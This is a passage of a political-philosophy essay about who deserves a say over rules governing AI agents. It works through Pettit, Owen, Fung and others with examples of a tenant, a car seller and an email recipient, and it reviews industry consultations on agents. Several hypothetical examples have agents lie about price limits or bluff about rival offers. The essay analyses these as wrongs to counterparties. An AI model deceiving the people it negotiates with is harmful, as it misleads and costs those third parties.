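Dev seems to have two reasons to want a say in the photograph rule, since it binds him and can leave him without heating. Goodin and Arrhenius think these two kinds of reason belong together. They suggest in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the best way to resolve the all-subjected principle's difficulties may be to treat it as part of the all-affected principle, which it needs as a supplement anyway.

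### Subjection as one way of being affected

On this view, a rule affects the people it binds because it changes what they may do. Everyone subject to a decision is therefore also affected by it, but some people are affected without being subject to it, such as those who eat Bavarian sausages or drink from a polluted river. The all-affected principle gives these people a claim to a say in the decision.

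Whether S is part of A depends on what counts as an effect. Suppose a law requires private sellers to answer an agent's first message within a day, and Ben always answers within an hour, so he neither gains nor loses by the law. If a decision affects only those who gain or lose by it, the law binds Ben without affecting him, and S is not part of A. One could reply that he might fall ill one day and miss the deadline, but this works only if the all-affected principle counts possible effects. Otherwise, to keep S within A, one has to count the duty itself as an effect, even when it makes no difference to his life.

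Defenders of the all-subjected principle need to keep it distinct from the all-affected principle, so Goodin and Arrhenius, in their chapter of Bowman, define liability to prosecution without regard to how likely prosecution is, because a test of likelihood would be about probable effects.

Even if everyone in S is also in A, being bound may be a different reason for giving them a say than being affected. Similarly, robbers delay their victims, but that is not why robbery is wrong. The reason matters when claims compete. If being bound is just one effect among many, a law that requires a company to fill in one short form a year affects it very little, and Ana, who loses 4.3 hours a year to emails, could have a stronger claim than the company. If being bound is a special kind of wrong, her lost hours may not outweigh it.

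### Being ruled and losing out

The opposing view starts from the ideal of self-government. In Kelsen's version, which Beckman cites, a person is politically free only if he takes part in creating the legal order he is subject to. This does not depend on what anyone gains or loses. Ben loses nothing under the law on answering messages, but other people have decided what he must do. He would lose much more if hail dented his hatchback and took $500 off its price, but that would not subject him to anyone's rule.

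We can test whether the two wrongs differ by imagining that people are compensated for them. Arrhenius holds that full and certain compensation removes a person's claim to take part in a decision. That seems roughly right for the $500 Ben might lose to a bluff, but wrong for a prisoner who has no vote. Even if the state fully compensated him for every loss its laws caused him, he could still object that it governed him without giving him any part in its decisions.

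A defender of the all-affected principle can include an interest in not being ruled by others among the interests that count. This would keep S inside A, but it would also concede most of what the other side wanted, because money could not compensate someone for a setback to that interest.

An argument for including people who are bound does not by itself justify excluding everyone else. That requires a further premise, such as Andrić's idea that a democratic group governs itself and nobody else. Goodin and Arrhenius note that extreme supporters of the all-subjected principle may claim that only being bound matters. Ana would then have no claim to a say as a recipient of emails, though a legislature could still protect her and the payroll company might still have a duty not to pester her. A more plausible conclusion is that someone who is affected but not bound has a claim, but a different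 one from that of someone who must obey.

### Warren's combination of the two

Warren comes close to this position in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. He accepts that subjection is one important kind of affectedness but has two complaints about building a theory on it. The first is that the all-subjected principle is tied to democratising states, when even powerful states do not control everything that matters to their citizens' self-government. This is less of a problem for Beckman and Bengtson, who extend the principle to companies and clubs. Warren's second complaint is that the principle covers only how to avoid illegitimate subjection, not what people might achieve by acting together. Ana's case illustrates this. Nobody is ordering her about, but she needs other people to agree on limits to get the usable inbox she wants.

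Warren accepts the all-subjected view that votes partly reflect the burdens of citizenship, such as paying taxes for other people's schools. If people with more at stake got more votes, those who carry the burdens might stop supporting such services. So he keeps votes equal and scales only other kinds of influence to what people have at stake. He compares this to health care in Canada, where everyone has the same right to treatment but the sick need more of it. On this approach, Ana and Dev have equal votes on their country's laws, but Dev has a much stronger claim to influence beyond his vote.

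Warren also thinks people can realise the all-affected principle partly by choosing whom to deal with. He takes the idea from Christiano, who argues that people can choose the dealings that serve their more important interests if they can join and leave, or buy and sell, on fair terms. Ben already has some influence of this kind because he can wait for another buyer, but Chloe has less and Dev has almost none.

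### Power that nobody has to answer for

Warren counts domination among the effects that matter. Others think domination is a more basic complaint that both principles miss by focusing on decisions rather than on who has power over whom. Gray, in *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, argues that people who demand democratic inclusion are demanding not to be under others' arbitrary and one-sided power.

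Suppose the management company's agent classes Dev's boiler as urgent without asking for a photograph, and a plumber comes that afternoon. Dev has lost nothing and hasn't had to obey any rule. But the company could bring in the photograph rule tomorrow, and he couldn't do anything about it.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives an exact account of this complaint. He begins with interference. One agent interferes with a person's choice by doing any of the following:

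- removing an option
- replacing an option with a different one, typically by attaching a cost or penalty to it
- misrepresenting an option, through deception or manipulation
- credibly threatening to do one of these things

An agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will, even if it never does. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes.

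Many people have some power of this sort, so Pettit reserves the serious complaint for the domination of a person. A person is dominated only if the power threatens her basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in her society, such as managing her own affairs, moving house and making contracts. She is secure enough if she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. She may not need protection against interference that would do her very little harm.

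Pettit contrasts domination with subordination, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny considers the more basic wrong. A person is subordinated if someone else has greater power or status and this affects how they relate to each other. The stronger person may use or welcome the advantage, or the weaker one may submit to it. Kolodny thinks subordination is less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Only individual people can rank above or below one another in this sense, but a company can dominate someone without their knowledge.

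When an AI agent replaces a human, it can reduce subordination without reducing domination. A receptionist could be rude to Dev and make him feel like a nuisance. The agent may always be polite, and if only people can have a rank, it cannot be his superior. Yet the company has at least as much power over his heating as before. Kolodny could look behind the agent to the manager who wrote the photograph rule, much as he looks behind the state to its officials, but Dev may have no idea who the manager is. And as Pettit reads Kolodny, a weaker person can end his subordination by refusing to submit. Dev could refuse to submit and still have no heating, so domination seems to describe his problem better.

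### A tenant with no exit and a seller with other buyers

Pettit does not discuss landlords' agents, but his tests are easy to apply to them. The management company removed one option when it closed the phone line, and made another harder to use when it began to require photographs. It could do both at will, and the choices concern Dev's home. Whether it dominates him then depends largely on the law. He has little reason to fear the company if he can get an order for a repair quickly and for free, but good reason not to annoy it if he would have to hire a lawyer and wait for months.

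The agent itself may be the one dominating him. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of them, even if it only follows ready-made plans. His example is a team of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Software that decides which repairs are urgent has a similar role. But Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, and it is debatable whether software can be. The answer matters little here, because the company knows what it has put the agent in charge of and can change its instructions.

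If the buyer's agent lies to Ben about its price limit, then on Pettit's account it interferes with his choice by misrepresenting his options. Abizadeh's account leaves such manipulation aside. A low offer is probably not interference, since Ben remains just as free to sell elsewhere. He may have a complaint about the lie, but the agent does not dominate him as a person, because he can stop answering and sell to someone else, and so has no reason to fear or flatter it.

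That could change even if no buyer treated him any worse. Kolodny objects that if the power to interfere is enough for domination, every group that could gang up on someone already dominates him. Pettit replies that an agent with that power must already exist, not just be able to come into being. Suppose a thousand buyers each use a different agent. They might one day agree to boycott Ben, but nobody now has the power to make that happen. If a single developer's agents handled nearly all offers for used cars, that developer could shut him out tomorrow by blocking his listings, even from buyers who wanted his car. Ben would then have reason to worry about the developer's power, even if the offers he received were as good as ever.

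Pettit's account does not cover some losses. If buyers' agents kept prices down without anyone arranging it, as sellers' agents have kept prices up in experiments, Ben would lose money but might not be under anyone's power. Ana does not fear any of the companies that write to her, and each takes very little of her time. Domination explains Dev's complaint better than the all-affected principle does, but if domination were the test, Ana would have no complaint.

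### Young's broader definition

A broader idea of domination might include her. Wielinga and Buijsman's *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) takes its idea of domination from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote in 1990 that people live within structures of domination if others can determine the conditions of their action "without reciprocation". Others may do this directly or through the structural consequences of their actions.

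Wielinga and Buijsman argue that AI systems often shape people's actions, or the conditions in which they act. Their examples include social media feeds, search engines, software that assesses job applicants, and systems that Dutch authorities have used to look for fraud. They argue that such a system dominates people unless those people have some control in return over whoever develops or deploys it. People should therefore have that control, even if the system would produce equally good results without it.

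Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues as evidence that people care about more than results. In the experiment, groups could discuss and change the way an algorithm had divided goods among them. This made the participants see the process as fairer, although 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the process may have seemed fairer only because the participants found out that no better division was available.

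Young's definition clearly fits Dev, since the company sets the conditions for his repair and he has no influence over the company. It does not fit Ben, who can make a counter-offer or find another buyer. Ana is closer to Dev because she cannot control whether companies write to her, though Wielinga and Buijsman leave open how much influence over someone's actions amounts to domination.

But once structural consequences count, it is hard to say where domination ends. When a large employer moves to another town, it changes what thousands of people can do, and most of them have no control over the move. To decide which of them the employer dominates, we would have to ask how seriously the move affects them, which is the question the all-affected principle started from. Pettit's definition is more distinct from that principle because it depends on what someone could do to a person at will, rather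 than on everything that follows from a decision.

Where a person should have a say depends on more than who has power over her. One chapter in Fung and Gray's collection ties inclusion to an institution's power to advance the interests of the people it includes. By this test, a seat on a company's consultation panel is of little use if the company cannot or will not do what panel members need. A single developer could not do much for Ana, because its customers could switch to another developer. Dev's management company could drop the photograph rule immediately, but if the rule saves it money by putting tenants off, they might get further with a housing regulator. Warren adds that where no body can respond to an important problem, people should create one, and he cites the Paris climate agreement as a step towards this.

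### Whether law or competition would be enough

Even if the management company dominates Dev, it is not obvious that he should help write its rules. A law could require landlords to keep a phone line staffed by a person, so that he could refuse to use the agent. A tribunal could hear his complaint, or more landlords could compete for tenants. Any of these might free him from the company's power without giving him a say in the photograph rule. A vote might not free him. If the company had 400 tenants and the other 399 were happy to send photographs, he would lose and still have no heating.

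Pettit's theory supports this objection. He distinguishes domination by other private parties, including corporations, from domination by the state. He thinks law is both necessary and sufficient to remedy private domination, though it must include welfare laws so that need does not push people into contracts that put them in someone's power. If the law is inadequate, people can complain to the state even when nobody is to blame. He calls for popular control over the state itself, because people also need protection from domination by the state.

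Wielinga and Buijsman reply to a related objection, that EU citizens already vote for governments that make laws such as the AI Act. They argue that these laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated work would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI as long as they watermark the output. This is correct, but it does not follow that every choice a law leaves open is a form of domination. Legislatures deliberately leave people free to decide what to buy and how much to offer, and the buyer of Ben's car is using that freedom. The reply works only where the remaining choices give someone serious power over a person who cannot get away.

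Dev may be such a person. Pettit says a state could dominate its people if it could prevent them from leaving, single some of them out for worse treatment, or choose the laws for everyone as it liked. The management company has weaker versions of all three powers. A tenancy law could make moving cheaper and forbid the company to punish tenants who complain. Removing the company's discretion over general procedures is harder, because no legislature can list every question an agent may ask before it records a fault. When a state has this kind of discretion, Pettit wants citizens to share control over it on equal terms. Those who dislike a decision then have reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' hostility or indifference, but tenants who had no say in the photograph rule lack that reassurance.

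Pettit does not extend this argument to companies, and the comparison has a serious weakness. A legislature or court can overrule a landlord, whereas no higher authority can be relied on to overrule the state. If a tribunal could strike down an unreasonable procedure within a few days, the company's decision would no longer be final, and tenants would have much less need to help write its rules. They have a stronger case for a say in the rules if rulings take months, the agent's instructions change every few weeks and other landlords use the same system. Ben does not need to help write any agent's instructions to be free of domination, as long as he can turn to buyers whom no single company controls.

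## What kind of say each ground supports

Even if Dev and the other tenants have a claim to a say in the photograph rule, they may not have a claim to vote on it. The management company could give them a say in at least six ways:

- An equal vote: the company holds a ballot in which every tenant counts for one.
- A weighted vote: tenants who can't take photographs count for more than tenants who can.
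- Representation: somebody speaks or votes for the tenants on the body that decides.
- Consultation: the company asks tenants for their views and then makes up its own mind.
- Petition: tenants raise a matter themselves, and the company has to consider it.
- A right to reasons: the company must justify the rule to the tenants, including those it harms.

A petition lets tenants pick the subject, whereas in a consultation the company picks it. If the company consults tenants about how many photographs to require, they may not get to ask why it closed the phone line. Only a vote, or a representative with a vote, lets tenants help decide the outcome, but a vote isn't always worth more to Dev than a right to reasons. With 400 tenants, his vote will hardly ever change the result, whereas a right to reasons could get the rule dropped if a tribunal can strike down rules the company fails to justify.

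### Owen on members and outsiders

The political philosopher David Owen thinks that being affected and being subject support different kinds of say. In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), he considers two arguments for letting everyone affected take part in a decision. Goodin's is that their interests interlock, and the other is that power should track the interests it affects. Owen concludes that neither argument shows that affected people have a right to take part, but that both show that decision-makers must justify themselves to everyone affected.

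Once a polity exists, the right to take part belongs to those subject to its authority. Owen gives affected people a larger role earlier, before anyone has decided whether to set one up. He is writing about political communities, but a new technical standard is similar in some ways. Sellers and receptionists might have a claim to help decide whether to create a Personal Agent Protocol, but once it exists, only a claim to be given reasons for what it contains.

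In openDemocracy's *Who are ‘the People’ in a People’s Constitutional Convention?*, Owen applies his view to a possible UK constitutional convention. He would include prisoners and citizens living abroad, because the constitution binds them. He would also include foreign residents, who are often more exposed than citizens to the arbitrary power of officials and employers. People who are neither citizens nor residents could make representations, and the convention should consult them widely, but they probably shouldn't vote. Owen takes his reason for this limit from Christopher McMahon, who holds that democracy gives people a say in what they themselves will do as members of a group. The right to take part therefore belongs to people whose actions the decision guides.

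On this view, the payroll company owes Ana reasons for letting its agent write to her four times, but not a vote. The norm guides what the agent and the company's staff do and leaves her free to do as she likes. Even a right to reasons would change a good deal, since the company could hardly justify its limit to her without telling her what the limit is.

Dev is more like a foreign resident, because he has to follow the company's procedures for as long as he rents the flat. But the company's rules cover only his tenancy, while a constitution governs most of what residents do. His membership could reasonably be as narrow as those rules, giving him a vote on how tenants report faults but not on which buildings the company takes on.

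Bauböck (2018), in *Democratic inclusion*, agrees with Owen about affected people but is less generous to those who are merely subject. He thinks that people whom a government coerces have a claim to equal protection of their rights, but that votes belong to people with a stake in membership of the political community. He points to the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees equal protection of the laws to any person within a state's jurisdiction but defines citizenship separately. If the same reasoning applied to landlords, Dev's subjection would entitle him to protection from unreasonable procedures but not necessarily to a vote on them. Bauböck recognizes that people need some assurance that those in power will protect them. For governments, his answer is that the people subject to power must oversee those who hold it. For a landlord, oversight by a tribunal might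 be enough.

Bauböck adds that decision-makers must hear affected people before deciding, because a later hearing can't influence the decision. If the payroll company had to publish its plan and invite comments before raising the limit, the bookkeeper whom no agent has contacted yet could object without first proving that an email had harmed her. However, Bauböck lets only members control the agenda. The company could ask Ana whether she would prefer one follow-up or four without letting her propose that agents get her consent before writing to her, which may be the option she cares about most.

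### Fung on influence in proportion to effect

Fung draws a less sharp line between members and outsiders. He thinks the natural reading of the principle of affected interests gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects their interests, though he leaves the details for another occasion. For him, someone has influence over an organisation whenever her interests or preferences have some causal effect on what it decides, so she can have influence without a vote and without doing anything.

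This gives him four modes of influence, which he illustrates with wages. Workers can bargain with their employer, or vote for politicians who pass a minimum wage law. They can also benefit from a welfare system that makes them less desperate for the job, or from a local culture that expects employers to treat workers well. An organisation must be open to at least one of these modes for every person whose important interests it regularly or deeply affects. Here is how the modes might work for Dev:

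| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Tenants negotiate with the management company over the photograph rule | Moving is cheap, so the company worries about losing tenants |
| Indirect | Tenants vote for legislators who require a staffed phone line | Property managers would be ashamed to leave a tenant without heating |

The passive modes fit Ben's position best. He never speaks to anyone who writes norms for buying agents, but sellers who can wait for a better offer limit how low those agents can usefully bid. This may not seem like a say, and Fung accepts that influence is not the same as democratic control, since even dictators avoid policies that would get them overthrown. Influence becomes democratic only if there is enough of it and people share it fairly. So a company could meet the requirement of at least one mode and still leave counterparties with very little influence.

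An organization can accept that it should answer to outsiders and still not do so. Fung describes a study in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked leaders of international charities and campaign groups about their accountability. The leaders said that they should answer to the people they helped, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members. A deployer's principals and paying customers are in the donors' position. Its counterparties are in a weaker position than the people a charity helps, because the agent's purpose isn't to help them.

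### Weighting votes by stakes

Weighted votes could also give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Angell and Huseby give an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who is for it, and very slightly to the other two, who are against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one. If each person's vote counts in proportion to her stake in the proposal, all three pass, and everyone gets her way on the matter she cares about most. Angell and Huseby defend weighted votes on grounds of autonomy, because they give people more control over their own lives than equal votes would.

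Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that equal votes show people equal respect only when their stakes are roughly equal. Otherwise, as Angell and Huseby quote them, "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes". But Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes differently. According to Angell and Huseby, they give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. If Chloe and the restaurant group each stood to lose $71 from a change in payment terms, Chloe's vote would count for more if she were worse off than the group.

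Angell and Huseby raise two main objections. First, officials would set the weights without knowing how people will vote, so people who are badly off might use their extra votes to support a policy that harms them. Second, people disagree about what justice requires, and this scheme adopts one answer before anyone has voted. The scheme could also give more weight to someone who is slightly worse off than she should be, but barely affected by a decision, than to someone whose life plans depend on it.

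The last point seems a fair criticism of how Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake, but Angell and Huseby need something similar to stop the rich from having too much power. They argue that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends, partly because autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. If so, they too would probably count Chloe's $71 for more than the restaurant group's.

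Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer to give everyone the same total voting power, which each person can divide among the decisions that affect her. This prevents people with many interests from having more power overall. Angell and Huseby reply that control over one's own life is what matters, and that equal voting power may not give people equal control.

### A vote on bluffing about rival offers

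These schemes can produce different results even in a simple case with invented numbers. Suppose a rule forbids a developer's agents from falsely claiming to have rival offers. The rule binds the developer and the 100 principals who use its agents. Someone proposes to lift it. The developer would gain 50 units of whatever matters, because its agents would be more popular. Each principal would gain 3 from better prices, and each of 100 counterparties would lose 4. Everyone votes for whatever benefits them.

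| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those whom the rule binds | 101 | 0 | Passes |
| Everyone affected, with equal votes | 101 | 100 | Passes |
| Everyone affected, with votes weighted by stakes | 350 | 400 | Fails |
| The developer and 100 people who are each both principal and counterparty, with equal votes | 1 | 100 | Fails |

In the weighted vote, the developer's 50 and the principals' 300 total 350, compared with the counterparties' 400. In the last vote, each person gains 3 as a principal and loses 4 as a counterparty, so everyone is worse off by 1 and votes against.

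Giving the counterparties equal votes makes the result much closer, but they still lose by one. The deciding vote is the developer's, and it is debatable whether a company should have a vote at all. Without that vote, the result is a tie, and the counterparties still have no protection from bluffing, even with the votes they seem entitled to under the all-affected principle.

The weighted vote blocks the change, which would do 50 units more harm than good. But the result depends on accurate measurement. If each counterparty really lost 3.4 rather than 4, the proposal would pass by 350 to 340. Voters couldn't be relied on to report their own stakes. They would have every reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic's market experiment showed that people often can't tell what an agent has cost them. Weighting could also favour the developer. If it stood to gain 150 rather than 50, the proposal would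 pass by 450 to 400. Angell and Huseby could answer that a company's profits matter only as far as they affect people's lives, but that makes the stakes even harder to measure.

Counterparties fare worst under Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, because people who deal with many companies' agents would have to spread their influence across many ballots, while those companies' customers could concentrate theirs. Suppose each counterparty deals with agents from five developers, each of which holds its own ballot, while each principal uses only one developer's agent. If the counterparties divide their voting power evenly, each has a fifth of a vote in this ballot, and the proposal passes by 101 to 20.

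When the same people fill both roles, each voter can weigh the gain against the loss for herself, so nobody needs to measure them. This is a good reason to leave general rules on bargaining to a body drawn from the whole population rather than to a developer's customers. The argument applies fairly well to Ben, who also buys cars, less well to Ana, who sends no sales emails, and hardly at all to Dev, who will probably never manage a block of flats.

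### Whether outsiders should have an equal say in a company

William Chan, who teaches at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that AI companies may give outsiders less say than their own employees. He does so in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, a journal article that Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr William Chan* dates to 2026. Chan is discussing proposals to include the public in designing AI products and in the committees that oversee them. He asks whether outsiders have a claim to take part on the same terms as staff, and considers four possible grounds:

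- The company's decisions affect them.
- They share the solidarity that helps a group decide well together.
- They are subject to the company's authority.
- Including them would have good effects, such as better decisions.

Chan thinks outsiders meet only the first of these, which supports giving their views modest weight. Employees have a shared identity and must obey their managers, so their claim to an equal say is much stronger.

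Solidarity among employees is a doubtful reason to prefer them when the decision is about people outside the company. In the bluffing vote, the developer's staff would probably share its interest in selling more agents, and the closer their bond, the less they might think about Ben. Chan favours workplace democracy, but he acknowledges that the staff of a democratic company might unanimously support unethical uses of AI, so he also wants democratic states to exert more control over technology companies.

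Chan's claim about subjection holds for Ana but not for everyone. He says employees are subject to their company because they have little freedom to disobey unless they are prepared to be sidelined or to leave. By that standard, Dev is subject to the management company, since he can ignore its procedures only if he is prepared to go without heating or move out. Chan is writing about companies that develop AI and has no reason to consider landlords, but his argument can't show that outsiders in general lack a claim against the companies that use agents.

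Chan doubts that outsiders know enough for their inclusion to improve technical decisions, and he points out that companies can already collect their views while leaving experts in charge. His doubt is plausible for the design of a model, but less so for the photograph rule, where a blind tenant knows something that the people who wrote the rule may never have thought of. She could tell them in a consultation, though, so her knowledge is a reason to consult her rather than to give her an equal vote.

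Chan also argues that the demand to democratise AI is trivial if it means giving outsiders some influence, since hardly anyone would object, but needs a much stronger justification if it means giving them an equal say. Many arrangements fall between the two. A tenants' representative with one of nine votes on the management company's board would not have an equal say, nor would a tenant who can have a decision overturned on appeal, yet few companies would regard either arrangement as trivial.

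### Himmelreich's case and the role of legislatures

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects much of this agenda in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He opposes calls for more people to take part more directly in more decisions about AI, arguing that such participation meets no real need for democratic legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He would rather make the public bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

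The time that participation takes is a serious problem for small claims. A one-day forum takes each participant about eight hours, nearly twice the time Ana loses to agents' emails in a year. If all seven million recipients in her example attended one, they would spend 56 million hours discussing emails that take them 30 million hours a year. A random sample of 500 people would spend 4,000 hours. So even if millions of people have a claim to a say, it makes sense for most of them to have that say through a sample or a representative.

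Someone who objects that participation is redundant could tell counterparties that elected legislatures already represent them. Ana and Ben can vote for people who could limit follow-up emails or ban bluffing. A legislature also has some of the advantages of the last vote in the table, because its electorate includes both the people who use agents and the people who deal with them.

Fung answers a general version of this reply by arguing that states often can't protect people's interests through law alone, even within their own borders. His example is workplace discrimination in the United States, where laws ended much of the open exclusion of women and people of color but did less about subtler patterns in mentoring, evaluation and informal networks. These patterns vary between workplaces, and even the people involved may not recognise them. Drawing on the legal scholar Susan Sturm, he reports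 that employees and managers in many workplaces made more progress by studying their own practices together.

Rules for agents probably divide similarly. A law can forbid agents to invent rival offers, since that is the same wrong whoever commits it. But no law can foresee everything a landlord's agent may ask, and the people who use that agent are much more likely to notice what goes wrong. The reply from legislatures is therefore strong against Ben's claim to a say in a developer's norms, but much weaker against Dev's claim to a say in his landlord's.

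It may be too optimistic about Ana as well. The emails cost her about $130 a year, which is hardly enough to make her write to a politician, while a company that sells through agents has good reason to employ a lobbyist. Chan observes that technology companies have far more power than ordinary citizens to shape what legislatures discuss. He doubts that giving more people the vote would help, because the problem is that democratic institutions have so little control over companies. If he is right, better protecting legislators from lobbying would help Ana more than giving her a seat at the payroll company.

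### Counterparties abroad

A foreign counterparty has no vote for the legislature that regulates the developer. Himmelreich describes the scale of this problem when he writes that "the society that lives under AI is the global society". An agent can write to Ana from any country, and several countries' laws may govern the companies behind it.

Two countries could hold a joint referendum if the matter were important enough. Bauböck discusses this for nuclear power plants near a border and argues that a proposal should need a majority in each country, because otherwise the larger country would decide for both. Suppose that in the bluffing vote, the developer and its 100 principals live in one country and the 100 counterparties in another. The proposal passes by 101 to 100 if all the votes are counted together, but fails if it needs a majority in each country, because all the voters in the counterparties'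 country oppose it.

Bauböck admits that few countries would want to give their neighbours a veto. A veto would be far harder to accept for agents that work worldwide, since a single country could keep a rule from changing for everyone else. He also considers Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's proposal to reserve seats in every national parliament for delegates elected by non-residents. Bauböck thinks this would let outsiders help set a country's agenda, which he believes should be left to its members. He is more comfortable with delegates who have a mandate on particular issues and sit on consultative bodies. Such delegates could at least tell a legislature what its companies' agents were doing to people abroad, who can't vote there.

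A simpler solution is for Ana's own country to regulate the agents that write to its residents, as California does with bots that mislead people in the state to sell them something. She could then vote for the legislature that made the rule. But in Miller's terms, her country would extend its domain to foreign companies, so on the all-subjected principle those companies' owners might have a claim to a say in its law. A small country may also find it hard to enforce such a law against a company with no office or property there.

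Fung looks to international bodies, direct negotiation with companies, and campaigners where law can't reach. He suggests that the singer Bono's advocacy gave Africans with AIDS a little influence over foreign governments and drug companies, whether or not Bono could claim to represent them. A consumer organisation could do the same for people abroad who receive emails from an AI agent. Nobody would have elected it, but it could make a company explain itself to people who would otherwise get no answer.

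### Consultations on AI agents

Companies have begun to consult the public about agents. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies can make AI governance more accountable and transparent, but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratise it. Even if these consultations don't make governance democratic, they could be valuable to counterparties, depending on whom the companies ask and what they ask.

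The largest joint effort on agents so far is a forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India received briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the materials for accuracy and balance. The method, called Deliberative Polling, is meant to show what people think once they have had a chance to learn about a subject.

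Participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial tasks. They became more open to these with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

The samples represented the general public in both countries, so they very likely included people who had received an agent's email or soon would. But the questions mostly addressed them as people who might use an agent. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A linked survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the forum, also mostly addressed people as potential users. The non-profit's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks how much leeway agents should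 have when they act for users, and its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* discusses agents that negotiate "on our behalf". *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes an earlier forum by Meta and Stanford about how agents should treat their users. None of these accounts mentions anyone who took part as a counterparty.

Suppose a pollster asks the 100 people in the bluffing vote, who all fill both roles, whether their own agents should be free to bluff. If they think only of the 3 units they would gain as principals, all 100 may say yes. If asked instead whether other people's agents should be free to bluff them, they will think of the 4 units they would lose, and all 100 may say no. The sample is equally representative both times. A company that asks only about people's own agents could therefore consult a perfectly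 representative sample of the public and still learn nothing about what people want as counterparties.

The safeguards that participants chose fit this pattern. Requiring a buyer to approve each purchase protects him from an agent that spends too much, but it doesn't stop the agent from lying to Ben. Meta also reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Disclosing this would help counterparties more, including Ana, who receives sales emails under a human first name, if companies told the strangers their agents contact as well as their own users.

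It is hard to tell what the forum changed. Neither Stanford nor Meta names a product or policy that a company altered because of it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already company priorities. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

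OpenAI's collective alignment project had a clearer result. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. They mostly agreed with the text, and OpenAI revised some of the parts they disagreed with. But the participants were judging a model's answers to users, not how an agent should treat a stranger. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic had earlier worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 people draft principles for AI.

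Who takes part can matter as well as what they are asked to imagine. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that where users and non-users disagreed in an earlier forum on chatbots, the non-users were generally more cautious. A developer that surveys only its customers will probably hear less caution than one that surveys everybody, and it will miss people like Ana if they don't use agents.

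A consultation on legislation came closer to asking people about decisions that others make about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions. People discussing such a law can easily imagine an algorithm assessing them. In a forum on AI wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) had 319 Americans discuss data sharing and the roles of companies and government, and surveyed a control group that did not deliberate. Wearables raise a similar problem to agents because they can record people who never chose to use them.

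Adapting these methods to counterparties would not be difficult. A forum could have participants answer each question about agents twice, once as the person who sends the agent and once as the person who receives its message. It could also recruit people who have often dealt with other people's agents, such as receptionists, small suppliers and private sellers. Developers would have to find these people through a sample, because they don't know whom their models will contact. The management company doesn't need a sample, because it has every tenant's address and could ask all 400 about the photograph rule this week.
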